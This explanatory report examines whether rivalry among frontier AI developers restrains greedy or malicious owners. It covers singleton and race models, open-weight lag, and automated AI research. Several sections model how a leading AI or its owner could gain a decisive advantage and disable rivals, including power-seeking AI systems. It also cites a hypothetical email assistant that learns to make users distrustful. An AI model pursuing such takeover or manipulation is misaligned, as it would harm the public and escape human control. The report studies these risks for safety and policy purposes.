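# Rival developers of powerful AI: whether competition restrains greedy or malicious owners

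## What is the worry about rival AI developers and their owners?

A small number of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these developers, which may be a company, a laboratory or a state body, decides what its system learns, how the system behaves and who may use it. The owner is the person, company or government with the final say over what the developer trains and instructs the system to do. The developer and owner are often the same body. When they are not, as when a founder holds a controlling share or a ministry directs a laboratory, the owner's aims matter more because an owner can overrule or replace staff who object.

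The worry is that a powerful AI system does more or less what its owner trained it to do, and that the owner may be greedy or malicious. A greedy owner puts profit or market share ahead of preventing harm to others, for example by continuing to offer a chat assistant that makes lonely users dependent, because dependent users pay. A malicious owner wants to do harm or gain power illegitimately, for example by using a system to find and silence opponents. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, at least early on.

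Better engineering does not remove this problem and may make it worse. Alignment research tries to make AI systems use their abilities in line with human intentions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that these can be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with a malicious owner would help that owner do harm more reliably.

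Many people hope that rival developers will restrain a bad owner. If several developers hold systems of similar strength, competitors can win over the owner's customers and staff, expose what the owner is doing, or block it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument about states in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. These protections disappear in a world with a single government.

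The worry is that competition makes every developer less careful about safety. Testing takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage when the first to market takes the largest share. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at the AI company OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they otherwise would. The extreme case is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety in response to one another until all take more risk than any of them wants.

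The hope and the fear can both be true, because the hope is about one bad owner among several decent ones and the fear is about what happens to the decent ones.

### From the singleton to the developers of 2026

Bostrom's 2005 note, which grew out of informal remarks from 2002, introduced a term the debate still uses. A "singleton" is a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough to defeat every threat. Bostrom argued that any singleton could solve problems of global coordination, including dangerous arms races. The risk is that "all the eggs are in one basket", so if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A singleton would therefore end the race but also remove the protection that rivals offer, and most later disagreement about competition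 in AI is over a version of this trade-off.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses how an AI project might reach such a position. Katja Grace (2014) sets out the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. A project would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, and would then have to use it. Much depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A six-month lead matters little if the takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts three months, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. Bostrom thought a singleton was the more likely result in the long run.

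Grace also cautions that the group working on a project can differ greatly in size from the group controlling it, and that an AI could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage if different parties control its many copies.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, says that this could happen by itself or that people could bring it about deliberately for safety. It names Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal supporter of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. Multipolar outcomes are also harder to analyse, since one has to know how the parties will deal with one another as well as what each wants.

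Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, arranged the problem as a chain of questions. Can humans build a superintelligent machine, and will they? Will the takeoff be hard or soft? If it is soft, will a global hegemon emerge, and will that hegemon be malevolent or benevolent? The chain is useful, but Bess asks about malevolence only where a hegemon emerges, and a malicious owner is just as possible among several equally powerful rivals.

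By then the discussion had begun to shift from a single imagined machine to companies and their incentives, with formal models of an AI race from 2016 and work by Askell and colleagues in 2019. Real rivals now exist. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems at a given time and their developers. As of late 2026, the main developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the five with the most computing power according to the research group Epoch AI in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The main developers in China are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which the State of AI Report counts as closest to the frontier. These developers are not evenly matched. In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), a portfolio manager judged that Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's companies had not caught up with OpenAI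 or Anthropic.

### Where an owner can shape a model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Developers adjust these parameters through stages of training, which Bengio and colleagues describe, and an owner can intervene at several points.

Developers first choose the training data. They collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter it to remove duplicates, reduce harmful content and balance topics. In pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, the model trains on billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model will know little about a subject that its developer has filtered out. But filtering data is a rather blunt way to serve an owner's interests, because the same data also gives the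 model its general knowledge.

Later training, called post-training, sets most of the behaviour that users notice. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The rewards often come from people who rate the model's answers, so whoever writes the raters' instructions strongly influences which answers the model learns to give, including on political topics. Post-training takes much less computing power than pre-training, but a lot of human labour.

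The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. A developer might use it to make the model brief, keep it off a subject or have it recommend the company's own products. Editing the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so an owner can make or reverse a change in minutes. Developers also place filters around a model to block certain requests or answers.

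Finally, the owner decides who gets access. A developer can sell a model to everyone, offer it to selected customers or keep it for its own use. Outsiders know least about the systems that companies run only internally. Axios reported in August 2026 that the leading laboratories held more capable models than those on sale, including some too sensitive for public release. Owners can also revise all of these decisions later, and developers keep updating their systems after release, so a model can change after users have come to trust it.

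The owner of an open-weight model gives up part of this control, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. Whoever downloads it controls the system prompt and decides who can use that copy. The copy keeps the results of its training, including any flaws, unless the new user trains them away. A greedy owner can no longer worsen a copy on someone else's computer, but a malicious stranger can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can neither recall it nor make anyone install a fix. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026, so a malicious person without a laboratory has to wait only about half a year for similar capabilities.

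### A race between two firms, in numbers

Game theory can show how companies that all prefer caution can end up acting without it. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two firms developing the same kind of system might each choose to be careful or to hurry. The figures are invented and represent expected profits in billions of dollars.

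| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| Firm A hurries | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by hurrying and 6 by taking care. If B hurries, A earns 3 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and earn 3, although both would have earned 6 by taking care. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, and neither firm has to be unusually greedy to reach it.

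Small changes to the figures alter the result. Suppose customers can see which firm hurried, so that a firm that hurries alone earns only 5. There are now two equilibria, one in which both firms are careful and one in which both hurry. Which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A expects to earn 6p + 1(1 − p) by being careful and 5p + 3(1 − p) by hurrying, so care earns more when p is above two thirds. Alternatively, suppose the original table applies but a regulator fines any firm that hurries 3 billion. A then earns 6 by being careful and 5 by hurrying if B is careful, or 1 and 0 if B hurries, so A is careful regardless of what B does.

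Askell and colleagues use the same table with letters in place of numbers. Drug companies also gain from speed, and the paper argues that such outside pressure is the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and the market penalize them for failures. In 2019, all three looked weaker for AI companies.

The example simplifies reality, mostly in ways that make it too pessimistic. Real companies can choose how careful to be, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish a rival who breaks it. The example also assumes that moving first is an advantage, but in many industries the firms that come later do better. The table is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out everybody except the two firms. A price war traps companies in the same way, but the public can gain from it because customers benefit. When companies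 put speed ahead of safety, part of the damage falls on people who neither built the system nor bought it.

### Accident, greed and malice

Whether competition helps depends on the kind of harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI into six types by who was accountable, what they expected and what they intended. This report groups those types into three causes, plus the remaining harms that can't be attributed to any single owner.

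In an accident, the developer does not foresee the harm or its scale. In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, an email assistant suggests replies and learns from the ones users accept. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about the other person, so it learns to make them nervous. After some years, much of the population has become distrustful, which nobody intended. Competition raises the danger of accidents to the extent that it shortens testing.

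A greedy owner, unlike one who causes harm by accident, could find out about the harm but does not care to. In another story, a company's automated experiments show that its user base grows when users cause each other problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy. Outside auditors cannot make sense of the system, and the company goes on growing. Rivals might help here, since customers could leave for a better product, but only if they notice the harm. They have little reason to notice it if it falls on somebody else.

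A malicious owner intends the harm, whether as a criminal or on behalf of a state. The remedies for greed do little against such an owner, who may accept losses, does not depend on satisfied customers and has no interest in a safer equilibrium. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven and regard this as a kind of worst case, because other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development. They set malicious owners aside as an exception. Restraining malicious owners depends on whether others can detect and stop them.

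Adding rivals raises the chance that at least one owner is malicious, but it also adds owners who could resist. Suppose each owner independently has a one-in-ten chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one is malicious is then 10 per cent with one owner and about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five. If a sole owner is malicious, nobody is left to resist, whereas with five owners there will usually be several others who can. Five owners are therefore safer than one only if the decent owners can stop the malicious one in time.

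The remaining harms are ones for which no one in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. They also imagine a slower version, in which companies hand over management to AI because those that keep humans in charge cannot match their competitors' prices. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another and no longer need to serve people. Competition itself creates the pressure to automate, even though no owner in this scenario is malicious and most need not be greedy.

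## Would several rival systems emerge, or would one pull ahead?

Rivals can restrain a bad owner only if they still exist once AI has become very powerful. Bostrom thought that in the long run they probably would not. He reasoned that the takeoff would be fast and that the leading project's head start would grow during it, eventually becoming a decisive strategic advantage. The project's owner, or the AI itself, would then have a reason to use that advantage.

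A sceptic needs to refute only one of these steps. But the argument also has to fail for every later project, because one project that succeeded would end the competition for good.

### How a head start could grow

The argument that one project would pull ahead rests mostly on its lead in capability growing over time. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes an example from Bostrom in which a takeoff lasts one year and one project enters it six months before the next. The first project needs nine months to bring its AI from human level to the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The AI then needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence, in month 12. The second project, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The projects stay six months apart, but because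 progress speeds up, the first has a strong superintelligence while the second still depends on human engineers to improve its AI.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the common argument that no AI project would pull far ahead of the rest. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and with coalitions forming against the leader. Kokotajlo grants that no nation got far enough ahead in the Industrial Revolution to rule the others, but replies that a superintelligence could out-invent the rest of the world.

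The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the leading industrial nations kept one another in check but between them overpowered much of the rest of the world. People in their colonies gained little from the rivalry between Britain and France.

Ideas leak between developers as researchers talk, change jobs and work out from public hints how a rival did something. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something can be done seems to make it much easier to do. But ideas spread this way only as fast as people can work, and in Bostrom's one-year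 takeoff, a seven-month delay would be too long for a rival to catch up.

Hardware and energy limits are a reason to doubt a fast takeoff. An AI might think of a better training method in an hour, but somebody still has to train the next model, and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run. At that rate, a leader who is three months ahead completes one new generation before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. More chips would help, but they take years to arrive. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, a scenario analysis of the industry's costs, Matsuoka (2026) expects new memory-chip factories to add meaningful capacity only in 2027 and 2028, and describes nearly all data-centre sites as short of power. These limits matter less for improvements that need no new training run, such as better software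 around an existing model, though how far those could go is an open question.

An AI or an owner with large plans has a motive to remove anyone who could stop them, and even a fairly decent owner may fear that a rival will catch up and strike first. Yet the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. This is only one case, and the American stockpile was small at first, but it suggests that a lead doesn't by itself result in conquest. Much depends on who holds the lead, and a malicious owner is the least likely to hold back.

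### What a three-month lead becomes

Faster research can widen a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its follower and both are improving at today's pace. The leader then reaches the point where AI can do most of the research, and its progress becomes four times as fast. The follower needs three months to reach the same point. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old pace, so its lead grows from three months of progress at that pace to 12.

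The gap is simply the lead multiplied by the speed-up. The table gives it in months of old-pace progress.

| Leader's head start | Research 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 months | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 60 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 about 12 months apart, and they score 138 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A company with GPT-5.5 could win over most of the customers of a company stuck with GPT-4.1, but it couldn't overpower that company, let alone a country. A 30-month gap is slightly longer than the time from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A 60-month gap is harder to judge, particularly since later progress may bring abilities with more military use than earlier progress did.

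Once the follower has the same automated research, it also speeds up. If both then run at four times the old pace, the follower stays three months behind, a gap equal to 12 months of progress at the old pace. The leader therefore has about three months to use its advantage before the follower reaches the level the leader has now. The gap keeps growing only if the speed-up keeps growing, as in Bostrom's example.

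Copying affects the result as much as speed does. If leaked ideas and access to the leader's products double the follower's pace while it catches up, it arrives after six weeks instead of three months, and the leader is only six months ahead. In general, the lead is the figure in the table divided by the follower's speed-up. A leader that keeps its methods and best models inside the company keeps that speed-up close to one.

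### Attack, defence and the time between them

A large gap is still not a victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of what has to happen next. The paper is about AI systems that seek power on their own account, but the timing works in the same way for an owner who directs such a system. Three quantities matter: how far the second system lags behind the first (L), how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival (A), and how long the second needs to prepare a defence (D). The leader ends up alone if its attack comes before the defence is ready, that is, if

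A < L + D.

If the leader is 60 days ahead, and an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the attack is ready on day 6 and the defence on day 63, so the leader wins. If the leader is 15 days ahead and an attack takes 30 days, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow for uncertainty by treating each time as normally distributed. With standard deviations of 3 days for the lead, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, the 12-day margin has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning, compared with practically 100 per cent in the 60-day case.

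In another of their examples, the probability of a single winner is at least 92 per cent for somebody who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do argue provisionally, drawing on research into computer security, that attacks will take less time than defences and less time than the lag. If attacker and defender can each afford to find only one flaw in the defender's systems, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough money to find and repair nearly all the flaws is much better placed.

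The length and shape of the takeoff make no difference in this model, because both systems go through the same takeoff and its effects cancel out. Bostrom's position is stronger, because this result assumes that an attack takes equally long and works equally well however far apart the two systems are in ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if success depended on relative strength, as it surely does to some extent.

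In other ways, the model overstates the attacker's advantage. An attacker has to disable every serious rival and keep them disabled, while a defender only has to survive. Keeping copies of its AI on disconnected computers might be enough for that, and a state also has armies and perhaps nuclear submarines that a better AI cannot simply switch off. People who argue for racing a rival power tend to overlook this. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage over the others as a premise that needs its own defence.

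Whether the leader attacks its rival depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it values victory at 100, being left alone alongside its rival at 20, and a failed attack at 0 (the numbers are invented). It gains by attacking if its chance of victory is above 20 per cent. If retaliation makes failure worth −300, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep several systems in place even when the leader would probably win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two sides can't reach a settlement, since the leader could accept a concession and attack anyway.

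Additional rivals make a single winner less likely for a similar reason. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 66 per cent chance of beating all four (0.9⁴), if the contests are independent. They may not be, because rivals that run the same software share its flaws. Still, the attacker has to divide its resources, and a project that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But more developers also make it harder for everyone to agree not to build such systems. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend adding developers, although they tentatively think several systems are safer than one.

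### How close the developers are

Artificial Analysis runs AI models through a common set of tests and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. The leader changed repeatedly in 2026. In April OpenAI broke a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google to lead by three points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Anthropic took the lead in June, by four points. By mid-July its lead had shrunk to one point, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed six developers with scores above 50, up from two in early June. Anthropic had 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI 54, and Zhipu and Meta 51 each.

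Google was not among the six. In September, on a harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic and OpenAI at 53 each and Meta at 48, and Moonshot's model had dropped out of the top six. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows that by mid-November Anthropic led again and Google was back in second place. OpenAI took second place with a new release on 17 November. Developers that can change places this fast are close together, at least in the models they sell.

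Epoch AI's figures from May suggest that four American companies were within about two months of one another. OpenAI scored 159 on Epoch's scale, Google 157, Anthropic 156 and Meta 155. The best open-weight models were 8 points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones, so a month corresponds to roughly two points. By that conversion, Moonshot was nearly four months behind OpenAI. The margins of error are wide enough that even the order of the first four is uncertain.

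Estimates of the open-weight lag range from about 3 to 10 months, partly because they measure different things. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the first closed model to match the score of Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the leading model scored 60, so it was further behind the leader than that figure suggests. *How far behind are open models*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, and some seem to. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months.

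It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and finds that open models took about half as long in each period as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. In the latest period, they took between five and six months. Epoch AI instead compares open models with the frontier as it advances, and finds that the average lag grew from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Both findings can be right, because matching the model that began a period is easier than keeping up with its successors. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in their tests, but they preferred Claude for their own daily work.

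Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged China to be six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. The release doesn't quite contradict Amodei's estimate, because he was talking about cyber attacks and the benchmarks mostly measure other work.

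All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, but the gap between developers' internal models is what matters for whether a singleton emerges. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, whose public counterpart is Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If that assumption is right, Anthropic already had Mythos in May, when Epoch AI's index ranked the company third based on an older model. A follower four months behind the leader's public products could then be nearly eight months behind its internal models, though the gap would be smaller if the follower also had better models it hadn't released.

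### What keeps rivals out and what lets them in

Computing power is the highest barrier for rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. US export controls on chips put Chinese companies at a further disadvantage. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments rather than the final training run, and a follower that knows roughly what the leader did still has to experiment to find out how to make it work.

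The cost of entry is rising. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and expects it to cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, with the higher figure applying if memory chips remain scarce. Established companies also have an advantage in selling AI services. One that has already paid for its chips has to cover only electricity and upkeep, while a newcomer must also earn back the purchase price. Matsuoka calculates that the newcomer's costs are 3.2 times as high in 2026, falling to 1.9 times in 2027 before rising again to three or four times. An established company can set its prices between the two cost levels and make a profit, while the newcomer loses money for as long as its hardware lasts. A four-year projection of this market is uncertain, but the established company's advantage doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

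Rich latecomers can get around this by renting. SpaceX leased an entire data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, although the two compete. Money has not been short so far. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Developers without billions of dollars can enter the field by copying a rival's model. In a process called distillation, they put a very large number of questions to the model and train their own on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Distillation doesn't require a great deal of text. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller ones, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion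 from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a copier can get close to the original's broad abilities with several times less computing power.

Distilled copies are less capable than the original model, especially when they are small. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and 72 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. A copy with about a fifth as many active parameters scored 93 per cent in mathematics but only 49 per cent in science. Distillation also requires access to the original model, so a leading developer that kept its best system for itself or for chosen customers would stop others from copying it this way.

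In April Epoch AI weighed this evidence and judged that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough in methods might change that. Moonshot's third place in July looked like a counterexample, but the results on the harder index in September made it look less like one. Behind the frontier, entry keeps getting cheaper. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous frontier by building on open models to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million by 2030. The most likely outcome is therefore a few developers spending heavily at the frontier and many others some months behind. This outcome is multipolar as long as a lead of a few months gives little advantage.

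### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The speed-up in the three-month example was an assumption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathered what companies and outside evaluators had disclosed by November. Anthropic's models wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering there at any one time. By Anthropic's estimate, AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work that month, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's researchers used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own.

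These numbers measure how much work the AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. The parts of a project that remain slow limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at ten times human speed and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole project goes about five times as fast (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09)). At 99 per cent, it goes about nine times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues note that each further step towards full automation therefore brings a larger gain than the one before, and that Anthropic finds its agents' sessions are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for a person. A company that fears its rivals will find it hard to keep people involved in the work.

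METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to measuring the speed-up. Pistillo and colleagues report its finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI was likely contributing. More chips and staff presumably contributed too, so AI alone may have less than doubled the rate. AI systems also do best on well-specified tasks, and choosing what to investigate is harder to specify.

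Doubling the pace of research would turn a three-month lead into six months of progress at the old pace, but only if the follower had no similar help. At present, followers do have help. OpenAI also has agents working on research, and smaller companies can buy good models for their own. A leader could pull ahead if it had a system that it used for research and sold to nobody, or enough chips to run far more copies than anyone else. Epoch AI raised the second possibility in April 2026. It described the gains from AI-assisted research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It thought the gap between rich and poor laboratories could then widen even if their shares of computing power stayed the same.

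Forecasts differ on whether an early lead would last. Frontier companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors, with no human directing or approving the work, between 2027 and 2028. They also expect an early advantage then to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" (quoted in Pistillo and colleagues). Some researchers think that several years' worth of progress would then happen in one year, and that the pace would keep rising. The argument for slower progress is that steady improvement has so far required ever more computing power (Matsuoka puts the growth at about 2.5-fold a year for frontier training runs), and that even a million automated researchers would have to share the same limited supply of chips. On that view, the acceleration would level off and rivals would stay close behind the leader.

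Whether one developer pulls ahead depends on which of these forecasts is right. If the top developers are two months apart and research runs twice as fast, the leader's advantage would equal about four months of progress at the old pace. That is no more than open-weight models have recently trailed by, and far short of a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader has a hidden internal lead of four months and research runs ten times as fast, the gap would equal 40 months of progress, and rivals might not learn of it until the leader chose to use it.

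## What do models of an AI race say about safety?

A long lead makes a singleton more likely, but a short lead is also dangerous, because a developer that is only a few weeks ahead can't spend months testing a model without losing its lead. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to work out how much such a race reduces safety. They largely agree that a first serious rival makes a developer less careful, but disagree about whether a third or fifth rival makes matters worse and whether developers are better off knowing how close the others are.

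### How much safety a race costs

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race between n developers to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends before they finish.

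Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, so if µ is 10, skill usually decides the race. If µ is 0.5, a developer with no precautions beats a completely safe one, no matter how skilled the safe one is.

In the model, a developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Companies can have enmity in this sense without hating each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, suggests they might prefer a rival's success to a disaster if coming first brought only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy.

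The amount of safety in equilibrium depends on what the developers know. Suppose none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. The cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/n, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety.

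Suppose each developer knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against loss as before gives e(n − 1)s/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. This equation has the linear solution s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak developers therefore take more risk than strong ones, which can be careful because they will probably win anyway.

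If everyone's capability is public, only the gap d between the best two developers matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win with an AI that works with probability of about s − d, whereas staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to it. The leader can raise its safety to s = d/e, where the runner-up's two options are worth the same.

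Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of a disaster. The percentages below are for e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What developers know | Risk of a disaster | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | 42% | 67% |

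The formulas hold when µ is at most en in the first row, at most en − e + 1 in the second and at least e in the third. The 33 per cent figure comes from the case of two developers, where each one's safety is half its capability. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

Nobody has measured µ or enmity (e) for real companies, and e = 1 is the worst case that Armstrong and colleagues consider. In their model, less enmity always lowers the risk, so they recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

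### Should rivals know how close they are?

In this example, two developers run no risk if neither knows how close the race is, but a 42 per cent risk if both know exactly. Cutting corners on safety changes who wins only if the race is close. A developer that can't tell whether it is close stays careful, because taking the risk would usually gain it nothing. When both can see that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

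A race is usually less dangerous when each developer knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public, particularly when skill matters a lot. A developer that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two developers are close together. With two developers, enmity (e) at 1 and the importance of skill (µ) at 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private knowledge and nearly 10 per cent with public knowledge. The order can reverse when enmity is low and skill matters little. For example, with e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge.

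All this assumes that the highest score always wins, though research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker side can win. A state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one from 2013.

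In a less decisive race, disclosure can make both sides safer. Cutting corners on safety does little to help a state win, so even closely matched states have less reason to do it, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking such risks. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At that threshold, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as those that do, but this is not a practical policy because no developer will agree to ignore its own test results.

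Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest, believable disclosure might have slowed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two countries' satellite programmes were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The two cases show how the mechanism could work but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit the model and the United States had other reasons to want missiles.

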